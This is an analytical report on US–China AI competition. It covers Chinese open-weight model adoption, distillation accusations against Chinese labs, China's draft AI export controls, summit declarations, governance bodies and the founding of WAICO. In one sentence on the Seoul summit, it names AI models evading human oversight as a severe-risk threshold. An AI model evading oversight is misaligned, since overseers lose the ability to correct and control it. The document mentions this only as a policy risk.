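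However, other measures also show growing use of Chinese models. They were the basis for 10 percent of new derivatives (models adapted from another model) in November 2023 and 70 percent in February 2026. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the Chinese share of text processed by leading open models rose from 2.8 to 72.7 percent in 14 months. Longpre and colleagues distrust OpenRouter's figures because its users and models are not typical. But the figures mostly reflect the use of large models, so automated downloads of small ones cannot explain the increase.

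Price is part of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026, compared with $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on a benchmark index.

### Did American controls push China toward open models?

Open-weight models appeal to anyone who fears losing access to a foreign model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers toward open models, using Chinese policy documents, a list of open-model releases, GitHub records, research papers and US patents.

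The paper's main test counts forks, the copies of a GitHub project that developers make to use or change it, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022, and their expansions in October 2023 and December 2024. The test covers projects related to large language models and, for comparison, other projects.

Among developers whom the study associates with China, weekly forks (copies) of language-model projects rose by about one for every seven projects (0.143 per project), compared with about one for every 83 (0.012 per project) among those it associates with the United States. The gap was widest around the events that restricted advanced chips.

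Jin and colleagues say the pattern is "consistent with" a shift toward AI that developers can run and change themselves. The pattern does not establish that the controls caused the shift. The biggest problem is how they identified Chinese developers. They inferred location from the time of each fork, counting every fork up to hour 17 as Chinese and every later one as American. GitHub's public records use universal time. If the study does too, its "Chinese" hours include the whole European and Indian working day and the morning in New York. A worldwide rise in interest in language models would then look mostly Chinese, and the comparison with other projects would not correct for it.

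The timing is also a problem because DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, within five weeks of the last event, and developers had good reason to copy related code whatever Washington did. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidized American industry. A fork is a copy of a project, which might well be American, and doesn't show that the person who made it stopped using a closed model.

Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, China gained on the United States in the number of papers about making models smaller or cheaper to run. Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, though, so part of this gain would have happened without any shift toward such work.

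China's turn to open models has other explanations. Its five-year plan for 2021–2025 promoted open source before the 2022 controls. Many companies switched to open models only after DeepSeek's R1 became famous in January 2025. Baidu, for example, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. Latecomers also commonly give products away to win users from established rivals. Luong does not settle whether China chose openness or adapted to necessity. The controls probably contributed, since a chip shortage makes it harder to serve a closed model worldwide, but nobody has measured how much they contributed.

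### Use in research and in patents

Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American scientists mention Chinese open models in research papers at broadly similar rates, and that company researchers in both countries mention them too. US patents often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude, but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models but prefer not to say so in a legal document. That is plausible, but American companies may also build fewer products on them. Patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months, so patents are also slow to reflect models that became popular in 2025.

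In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles and trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only discussed one. Dunivin, who works in Stuttgart, used a DeepSeek model to label most of the training examples. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The most informative are those that used a single family of models, because papers that compare many models will include the popular ones anyway.

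| Model family | Share of single-family papers, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI, closed) | 44.2% |
| Qwen | 22.0% |
| Llama | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% |
| Kimi | 0.1% |

GPT's share was 80.9 percent in 2023. Chinese models took much of the share it has since lost, but researchers in China account for a large part of this shift. Dunivin estimates that in 2026, after adjusting for date and field, 37.1 percent of papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model. For papers with no visible link to China, the figure was 9.2 percent, up from 0.3 percent in 2023. Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than others to use Western open models, so a general preference for openness does not explain their greater use of Chinese ones.

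This is better evidence than the similar rates of mention in Jin and colleagues' study, which counted model names in titles and abstracts. Chinese models have a growing following abroad, but their users are still concentrated in China. Dunivin also points out that a researcher who moves from GPT to Qwen has only changed suppliers, so dependence is "distributed rather than dissolved."

### Distillation as a form of dependence

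Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, stores the answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them, and trains the student to produce similar text. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write examples. Developers routinely distill their own models. DeepSeek, for instance, used R1 to train smaller models built on Qwen and Llama.

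Distilling a foreign competitor's models makes a developer dependent on that competitor, though less severely than relying on foreign chips does. If an American company closes the developer's account, the models it has already distilled keep working, but it will need outputs from a stronger model to train the next one. A developer that relied on distillation alone would also find it hard to surpass the models it learned from.

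In September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), calls distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew. According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and got around the American companies' regional restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations". They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

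The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique and object to the unauthorized access and the scale. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), reports that distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. That defends the technique itself but does not answer the charge that companies broke the terms of services they had signed up for.

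People also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Scale and sophistication show how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. Billions of tokens are also a tiny part of a modern training run. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion would be less than 0.03 percent. But that share understates the value of distilled data, because developers use it in the last stages of training, where a few good examples can change a model's abilities considerably.

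Some of the advisory's details are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out after mid-2025, so they cannot have contributed to R1, the January 2025 model that made DeepSeek famous, though they may have helped with later versions of V3. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

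Distillation also cannot easily explain Chinese advances in efficiency, because a model's answers reveal little about its internal design. Luong credits Chinese developers with popularizing very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token, a design that is now standard. But one source blamed part of the delay to Z.AI's next model on American efforts to stop distillation. If that is right, at least one of the six companies still depended on distillation. The evidence best supports the view that distillation is an important shortcut for Chinese developers, who also do substantial work of their own.

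American companies can monitor how customers use their online models, but they have had trouble keeping Chinese developers out. Resellers hide who the real customers are, and the developers switch to another route when one closes. The advisory therefore recommends that companies share intelligence with each other and subtly alter the answers to suspicious requests to make the stolen data less useful.

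### China's draft export controls

China's government has meanwhile begun to treat its own AI as something to protect. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export bans and restrictions, which require a license for restricted technologies. Of the 40, 23 concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (商务部、科技部, 2026).

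The strictest category, a ban on exports, is fairly narrow. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the ban would cover core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defense, key infrastructure or core government work. AI that generates malicious code is also on the prohibited list, while AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a license.

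The rules for restricted technology depend on how a company supplies it. The table is based on the announcement and on the commerce ministry's explanation, as reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| It is already public through an open-source release or a paper | Outside the controls |
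| A company releases it as open source | Automatic license |
| Users reach the model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| A company runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic license available |
| A company installs the model locally abroad in other ways | Inside the controls |

This exempts only technology that is already public, though people often describe it as an open-source exemption. A new open release of restricted technology would still need a license, which the ministry promises to grant more or less on filing. The government would therefore learn of such releases and could later make the licenses less automatic.

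The draft was open for comment until November 15. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology or license it for use abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered, according to 上游新闻's *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary that rejects talk of a Chinese "AI ban." In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that the controls follow international practice and are not aimed at any country. Like the American controls, they require licenses for a technology in which the country is strong. They also favor China's partners, since the ministry promises easier terms for cooperation among WAICO members.

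### Whether wide use gives Beijing leverage

Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model typically lasts about six weeks, so users who want to stay current need a steady supply of new ones. Beijing could interrupt the supply of Chinese models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks since June 2026 about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. One option was to keep the most capable future models in China, though officials had not decided anything at the time.

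Luong worries more about influence than about a cut-off. Wide use of their models gives Chinese developers improvements and data, and she warns that the United States could lose the ability to set technical standards and norms for AI. Such influence works more slowly than a cut-off, but it still fits the hub attachment model.

The opposite argument is that nobody can take back a model once it has been downloaded. A company that runs Qwen on its own machines can keep doing so if relations with China collapse, and Alibaba cannot see how the company uses it. In Farrell and Newman's terms, there is neither a chokepoint nor a panopticon. Hugging Face presents open weights as a way for governments to reduce their dependence, because they can adapt a model to their own laws and languages and run it on domestic hardware.

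Users have also changed suppliers easily. Mistral's models were the basis for 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023, Meta's for 44 percent in August 2024 and Qwen models for 69 percent in February 2026. The lead changed twice in little more than two years, although the hub attachment model predicts that a leader will be hard to displace. Users also have American alternatives. Among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, compared with 4.4 million for the most popular Chinese model.

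The second argument is stronger for now. Beijing has almost no leverage over people who already have the weights, and if it withheld new models, many users would lose some quality or pay more, but few would have to stop work. Its leverage would grow if American and European developers stopped releasing competitive open models, because users would then have no other source of new ones. Beijing already has more leverage over customers who use Chinese models online, because the provider can cut them off. The draft controls apply to transfers of the technology itself but not to online access, so they favor the form of export over which Chinese companies keep the most control.

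## AI summits, safety institutes and the United Nations

Exclusion from governance forums harms a country less than exclusion from any other layer of AI. A Chinese developer needs chips to train a large model, but it can ignore a summit whose final statement is not binding. Hosts therefore decide whom to invite, and guests decide whether to attend and sign, mostly for political reasons.

China endorsed the final text at three of the four AI summits held between 2023 and 2026, and it takes part in the United Nations' work on AI. But it does not belong to the main groups whose members decide who else may join. The United States takes part in all of those groups, but since 2025 it has twice refused to back a text that most of its allies supported.

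### Who signed at the four summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, although some British politicians objected. According to BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety Bletchley Declaration* (2023), China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke on the first day with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, in the audience. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China and the United States, along with 26 other countries and the European Union.

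| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Seoul Declaration, by leaders | May 21, 2024 | Agreed | Not on the list |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 22, 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

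The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. It commits governments to study the risks together and develop their own safety policies, but does not limit what anyone may build.

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists ten countries and the EU, all of them American allies or close partners. The day after leaders adopted it, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out at what point a model's abilities would pose severe risks, for example by helping someone make biological weapons or by evading human oversight.

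China took part in the second day's discussions in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but it is not among the signatories, and the announcement gives no reason. Zhipu (now Z.AI), a Chinese company, signed a separate set of safety commitments at the summit.

China and the United States reversed positions at the Paris summit, where China signed the declaration and the United States did not. China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, who ranks well above the vice minister it had sent to Bletchley. Zhang offered to work with other countries on security and to share achievements in AI, RTHK (2025) reported. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Vice President JD Vance attended for the United States and warned against excessive regulation. Britain did not sign either,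 and neither country immediately explained why, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

The Paris statement says much less about dangerous models than the Bletchley statement. Its priorities are access to AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding concentrated markets, and it supports the plan for a UN scientific panel on AI, which the United States later opposed.

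With the New Delhi Declaration, both countries again endorsed the same summit text. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the summit as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. At first, 88 countries and organizations adopted the declaration. Three more joined within days, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Russia and Iran are among the endorsers.

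The summits gained many signatures partly because governments had to commit to less. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which the Embassy of India in Belgrade reproduces in full, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and mentions neither human rights nor catastrophic harm. On safety, it says that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important.

### The groups that choose their members

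Four other arrangements are harder to enter than a summit, though some only slightly.

| Group | How a country gets in | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | Accepts the OECD's AI recommendation; existing members agree by consensus | Member | Not a member |
| Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group | Supports the G7's voluntary principles | Member | Not on the May 2025 list |
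| Council of Europe AI convention | Signs and ratifies a treaty | Signed in 2024, has not ratified | Has not signed |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Joins through its national institute | Member | Not a member |

GPAI began in 2020 with fifteen founding members and merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. Its members are now 46 countries and the EU. Besides meeting the conditions in the table, an applicant must show that it promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights," supply qualified experts and pay €20,000 a year, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

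China accepted many of the principles behind GPAI before the group existed. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and the G20, which includes China, based its own principles on them that June, according to the OECD. But China has not taken the first step toward joining GPAI, which is to adhere to the OECD recommendation containing the AI Principles.

The G7 started the Hiroshima process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. It produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. Countries outside the G7 can support these by joining the Friends Group. The group had grown to 66 members by March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry's earlier list, in *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, includes Vietnam, Laos,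 Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates, so membership is not limited to democracies.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It would be the first binding treaty on AI and human rights. The United States signed on the first day. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified the convention.

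China's absence from this treaty is weak evidence of whether it wants to join, because China did not help negotiate the text. Until the convention takes effect, countries outside the Council of Europe can sign only if they took part in the negotiations, as the United States, Canada and Japan did. The convention takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and other countries become eligible to join after that, according to the Council of Europe.

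The safety institute network is the most selective of the four. Safety institutes, most of them government bodies, test advanced models for dangerous abilities and study how to measure those abilities. The network grew out of a leaders' session at Bletchley, which included ten countries and the EU, and a statement the same group made in Seoul, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The American government hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024.

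After a later meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). In July 2026, its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (UK AI Security Institute, 2026).

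### Why China is absent

China could be missing from these groups because it prefers to stay out, because it disagrees with the members about what AI governance is for, or because the United States keeps it out.

The strongest evidence that China was excluded comes from the safety institute network. The United States helped to found the network and hosted its first meeting, and the membership closely matched that of the earlier leaders' groups. China had attended the first summit, so its absence from the network was unlikely to be an oversight. But the other members had their own reasons for keeping the group small. Institutes that compare test results may handle security-sensitive information about how to make a model do something dangerous, and members would have hesitated to share that with China even without American pressure.

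Exclusion poorly explains why China did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement. Chinese officials took part in the discussions, and the signatories were a far larger group than the leaders' group, including Kenya, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Unless someone blocked China from signing without saying so, China chose not to sign. Exclusion also only partly explains China's absence from GPAI. Any member could veto China's application, and the United States probably would, but China has not taken the preliminary step that needs nobody's approval. It may see no point in applying if it expects to be refused.

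Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, develop the third explanation. They argue that Western-led bodies admit countries that share certain values and concentrate on rights and safety, while China promotes bodies that are open to every state and concentrate on development. To test this, they read the founding texts of fifteen AI governance bodies and agreements and gave each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on several principles. They then combined five of the scores:

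orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means a text leans toward rights and safety. The paper does not test these scores against China's actual record.

| Forum | Entry rule, as coded | Orientation | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | Agreed to the text |
| Seoul summit | Club | −0.5 | Attended, did not sign |
| GPAI | Shared values | −1.0 | None |
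| Safety institute network | Shared values | −1.0 | None |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Shared values | −1.5 | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | None |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Open to all | 0.0 | Takes part |

The orientation score predicts China's behavior poorly. China agreed to the Bletchley text, which has the same score as GPAI, but did not sign at Seoul, which leaned less toward rights and safety. It also signed the Paris statement, which calls for AI that is "human rights based." The language of rights and safety does not seem to deter Beijing from agreeing to nonbinding texts. The entry rule is a better predictor, since China is absent from all four bodies that Guey and colleagues class as open only to countries with shared values.

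The scoring formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that stressed all five equally would score +1 and appear to favor sovereignty and development. The scores are also the researchers' own judgments, based on what founders wrote rather than what members later did.

The shared-values rule is also looser in practice than on paper. The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs' Summary Statement 2026* (2026) says that GPAI's members want to expand "on the basis of shared values" and, in the same passage, welcomes Saudi Arabia as a new member. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so China's political system cannot be the whole obstacle to its joining. China's rivalry with the United States seems a better explanation, although Saudi Arabia has also accepted the OECD recommendation, which China has not.

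None of the three explanations covers every case. The United States and its partners probably chose to build the safety network without China, and China probably chose not to sign in Seoul. Different views of AI governance may underlie both decisions, but they explain American absences better than Chinese ones. The United States turned down the Paris statement on inclusion and sustainability and objected in principle to the UN's role in AI.

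China's preference for the UN also makes sense as a bargaining strategy. In GPAI, China would be an applicant to a group made up of dozens of US partners. At the UN, it already has a seat and usually speaks alongside the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries. This lets it broker between groups of states, which Goddard considers a source of power.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

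In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's AI proposals at the UN. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which China and many other countries cosponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States cosponsored. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither is binding.

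The Assembly then adopted resolution 79/325 on August 26, 2025, creating two permanent UN forums. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years and write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects (Minkara, 2026). The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and other groups discuss cooperation.

The United States had turned against the panel by the time the Assembly appointed it on February 12, 2026. An American diplomat objected that the panel went far beyond the UN's authority and expertise, according to The Republic. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, the United Nations (2026) reported. American allies in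 Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China and Russia.

The margin somewhat overstates the panel's support, because 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Still, hardly any government joined Washington in opposing the panel. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that the matter had been put to a vote.

The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration nine days after it voted against the UN's AI panel. The two decisions are fairly consistent, because the declaration only "takes note" of voluntary projects and creates no body with authority to assess anything. The panel cannot regulate AI either, but it will publish findings every year under the UN's name, and the American government cannot veto them.

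The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026, and ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The panel's first report informed the discussions. The main themes were unequal access to AI, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for more capacity and infrastructure.

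The meeting ended with a summary by the co-chairs, which records what they heard and does not commit any government to it, so the Dialogue has so far shown little more than that most countries want to discuss AI at the UN. On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres went further and called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework would test Beijing's support for the UN much more than the panel has, because independent overseers might want to examine Chinese models.

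Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) compares the Dialogue with other gatherings that summer. The G7 met in Évian in June, and in July China held its World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and founded WAICO. Guterres attended the Shanghai conference, which Xi Jinping opened, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand also attended. Both countries belong to the Hiroshima Friends Group, and Cambodia's telecommunications minister had given a keynote speech to that group in Tokyo in March. The divide between the American and Chinese governments has not yet forced smaller countries to choose between the two sides' meetings.

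### Direct talks and contacts between scientists

Washington and Beijing have also dealt with each other directly, holding their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is narrow and has no means of verification, but it is more specific than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts.

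Contact continued under President Trump, who held a summit with Xi in May 2026. The July talks touched on distillation but did not settle the dispute, and American security agencies made their public accusations against Chinese companies two months later. Trade and technology disputes like this one can easily take over a channel meant for discussing shared dangers.

Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It links existing universities, laboratories and research centers, while the British institute is a single government organization with staff who test models. The association gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart on AI safety, but it is less clear that it could commit Chinese companies or ministries to share test results.

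Senior researchers from China and the West have kept up contacts that their governments have not. Since 2023, they have met in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed joint statements on risks that no developer should take. Participants include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal.

A more recent example is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). Two researchers in Beijing and one at Cambridge led the work for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-backed organization. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax contributed, along with experts from the British Standards Institution and several European universities. Few of the contributors were American.

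Qiao and colleagues compared how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of advanced AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to August 2026. Most countries had institutions but were weaker at testing models and checking that developers keep their promises. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The researchers recommend that countries coordinate their safety tests so that the results are comparable, which is roughly what the network of safety institutes already tries to do without China.

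China's exclusion from that network may therefore harm both sides. Chinese developers are the leading suppliers of open-weight models, so institutes that develop common tests without Chinese colleagues leave out some of the most widely used models. The institutes can still download and test those models, but they lack a routine way to warn Chinese developers of a problem or to hear about one that Chinese testers found first.

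### Whether these forums are still US-led

Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the summits and drafted the texts, so the United States has never formally led them. The United States had more influence over the safety institute network, but Britain now coordinates it. GPAI relies on OECD staff and works by consensus, and the Council of Europe treaty is mainly a European project. In the UN vote on the panel, American allies took the same side as China. Most of the restricted bodies are better described as groups of American allies and partners than as US-led.

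Washington opposed a UN panel that Beijing supported, which fits the argument that the leading state can be the one that revises the international order. But Beijing risked very little by supporting it. The panel writes reports, and China had more to lose from voting against developing countries than from anything the panel is likely to publish. None of the texts China has signed obliges it to change how its companies build AI, so they don't show whether it would accept rules that did.

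American companies remain more central than the American government's voting record suggests. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders at the G7 summit in Évian and appeared to support closer G7 cooperation and fair access to AI products. It adds that the summit did not address how other countries should govern their use of American and Chinese AI. In June 2025, the supporters of the Hiroshima process included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese company.

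American AI companies can accept international safety commitments that their government does not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron promoted in November 2026. Six countries also signed, including France and Canada, but the United States and China did not, nor did Google, Meta or any major Chinese developer. The commitments are weak. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

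## The World AI Cooperation Organization

China belongs to none of the main AI groups that choose their own members, such as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and the network of safety institutes. In July 2026 it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which any state may ask to join. By the end of that month, 37 countries had signed the founding agreement. None of them is in the G7 or the European Union, and only China among them is a leading producer of AI models or advanced chips.

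### From a declaration to a signed agreement

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It was a list of principles with no organization behind it. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* traces WAICO to two of these principles. One is respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI. The other is that AI should be a global public good, developed under the UN, that narrows the gap between countries with the technology and those without it.

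Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on July 26, 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. China released a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan's principles include safety and control, but Guey and colleagues find that it leans toward sovereignty, development and openness. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

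Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. Eight more countries signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

| Region | Founding signatories, July 16 | Signed July 30–31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
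| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC calls all 37 countries members, but a country that signs a treaty usually still has to ratify it. The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications, according to Magliveras (2026). The published lists count signatures, so they do not show whether WAICO legally exists yet. SESEC describes WAICO's leadership and governance as unfinished.

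### Who stayed out, and who belongs to both sides

The absence of several countries that China courts is more informative than that of the United States and its closest allies, which nobody expected to sign. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong with China to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, but have not signed. Neither has Thailand, although its prime minister spoke at the opening of the 2026 conference. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended that conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments therefore attended without joining the organization.

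At least eight signatories also take part in groups that the United States or its allies lead:

- Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes.
- Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI.
- Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam support the G7's Hiroshima process.
- Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention.

Kenya is the most interesting case because it belongs to the safety network, which is small and excludes China. Signing in Shanghai did not require these governments to leave any other group. They also gave up little by signing, which is a reason not to read the 37 signatures as endorsements of China's views.

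WAICO's signatories have nearly half of the world's land and people, according to an estimate by a Chinese government-linked center that SESEC reports. More than a third of those people live in China. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) was more successful at attracting rich Western countries. Britain, Germany and France joined it over American objections. As a bank, it could offer them contracts and a return on capital. WAICO has less to offer them, and Magliveras thinks its promoters were never much concerned with Western states.

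### Rules that let others outvote China

WAICO's stated purposes are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap in access, and deal with AI's risks. Its mandate covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, encouraging open-source work, and aligning members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

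Magliveras finds that the agreement provides for only two organs. The Council, which includes every member, makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council also elects a chairperson, approves new members, and can create working groups or admit observers.

The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 could make a decision if everyone present voted. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two thirds.) With 37 members, 17 votes could be enough.

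China therefore has less formal power in WAICO than in the AIIB, where its vote share lets it block major decisions. Its influence in WAICO will depend on what it funds and supplies, and on how many members are willing to oppose the host country.

Entry into force requires only three ratifications, which allows WAICO to start quickly. But if only three countries had ratified, two could hold a meeting, and one of them could decide alone if the other abstained. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then amount to a bilateral arrangement. Its future would be in doubt if few other countries ratified.

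Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which sorts countries into contribution classes. The Council can also consider how developed a country is and what it can afford. WAICO may accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. It may also earn revenue from joint projects. These rules would allow a Chinese cloud company to pay for a training program whose graduates later became its customers.

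Membership is open to all states, with no test of values or political system. Applicants still need the Council's approval, so existing members can keep a state out. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but still owes any unpaid contributions.

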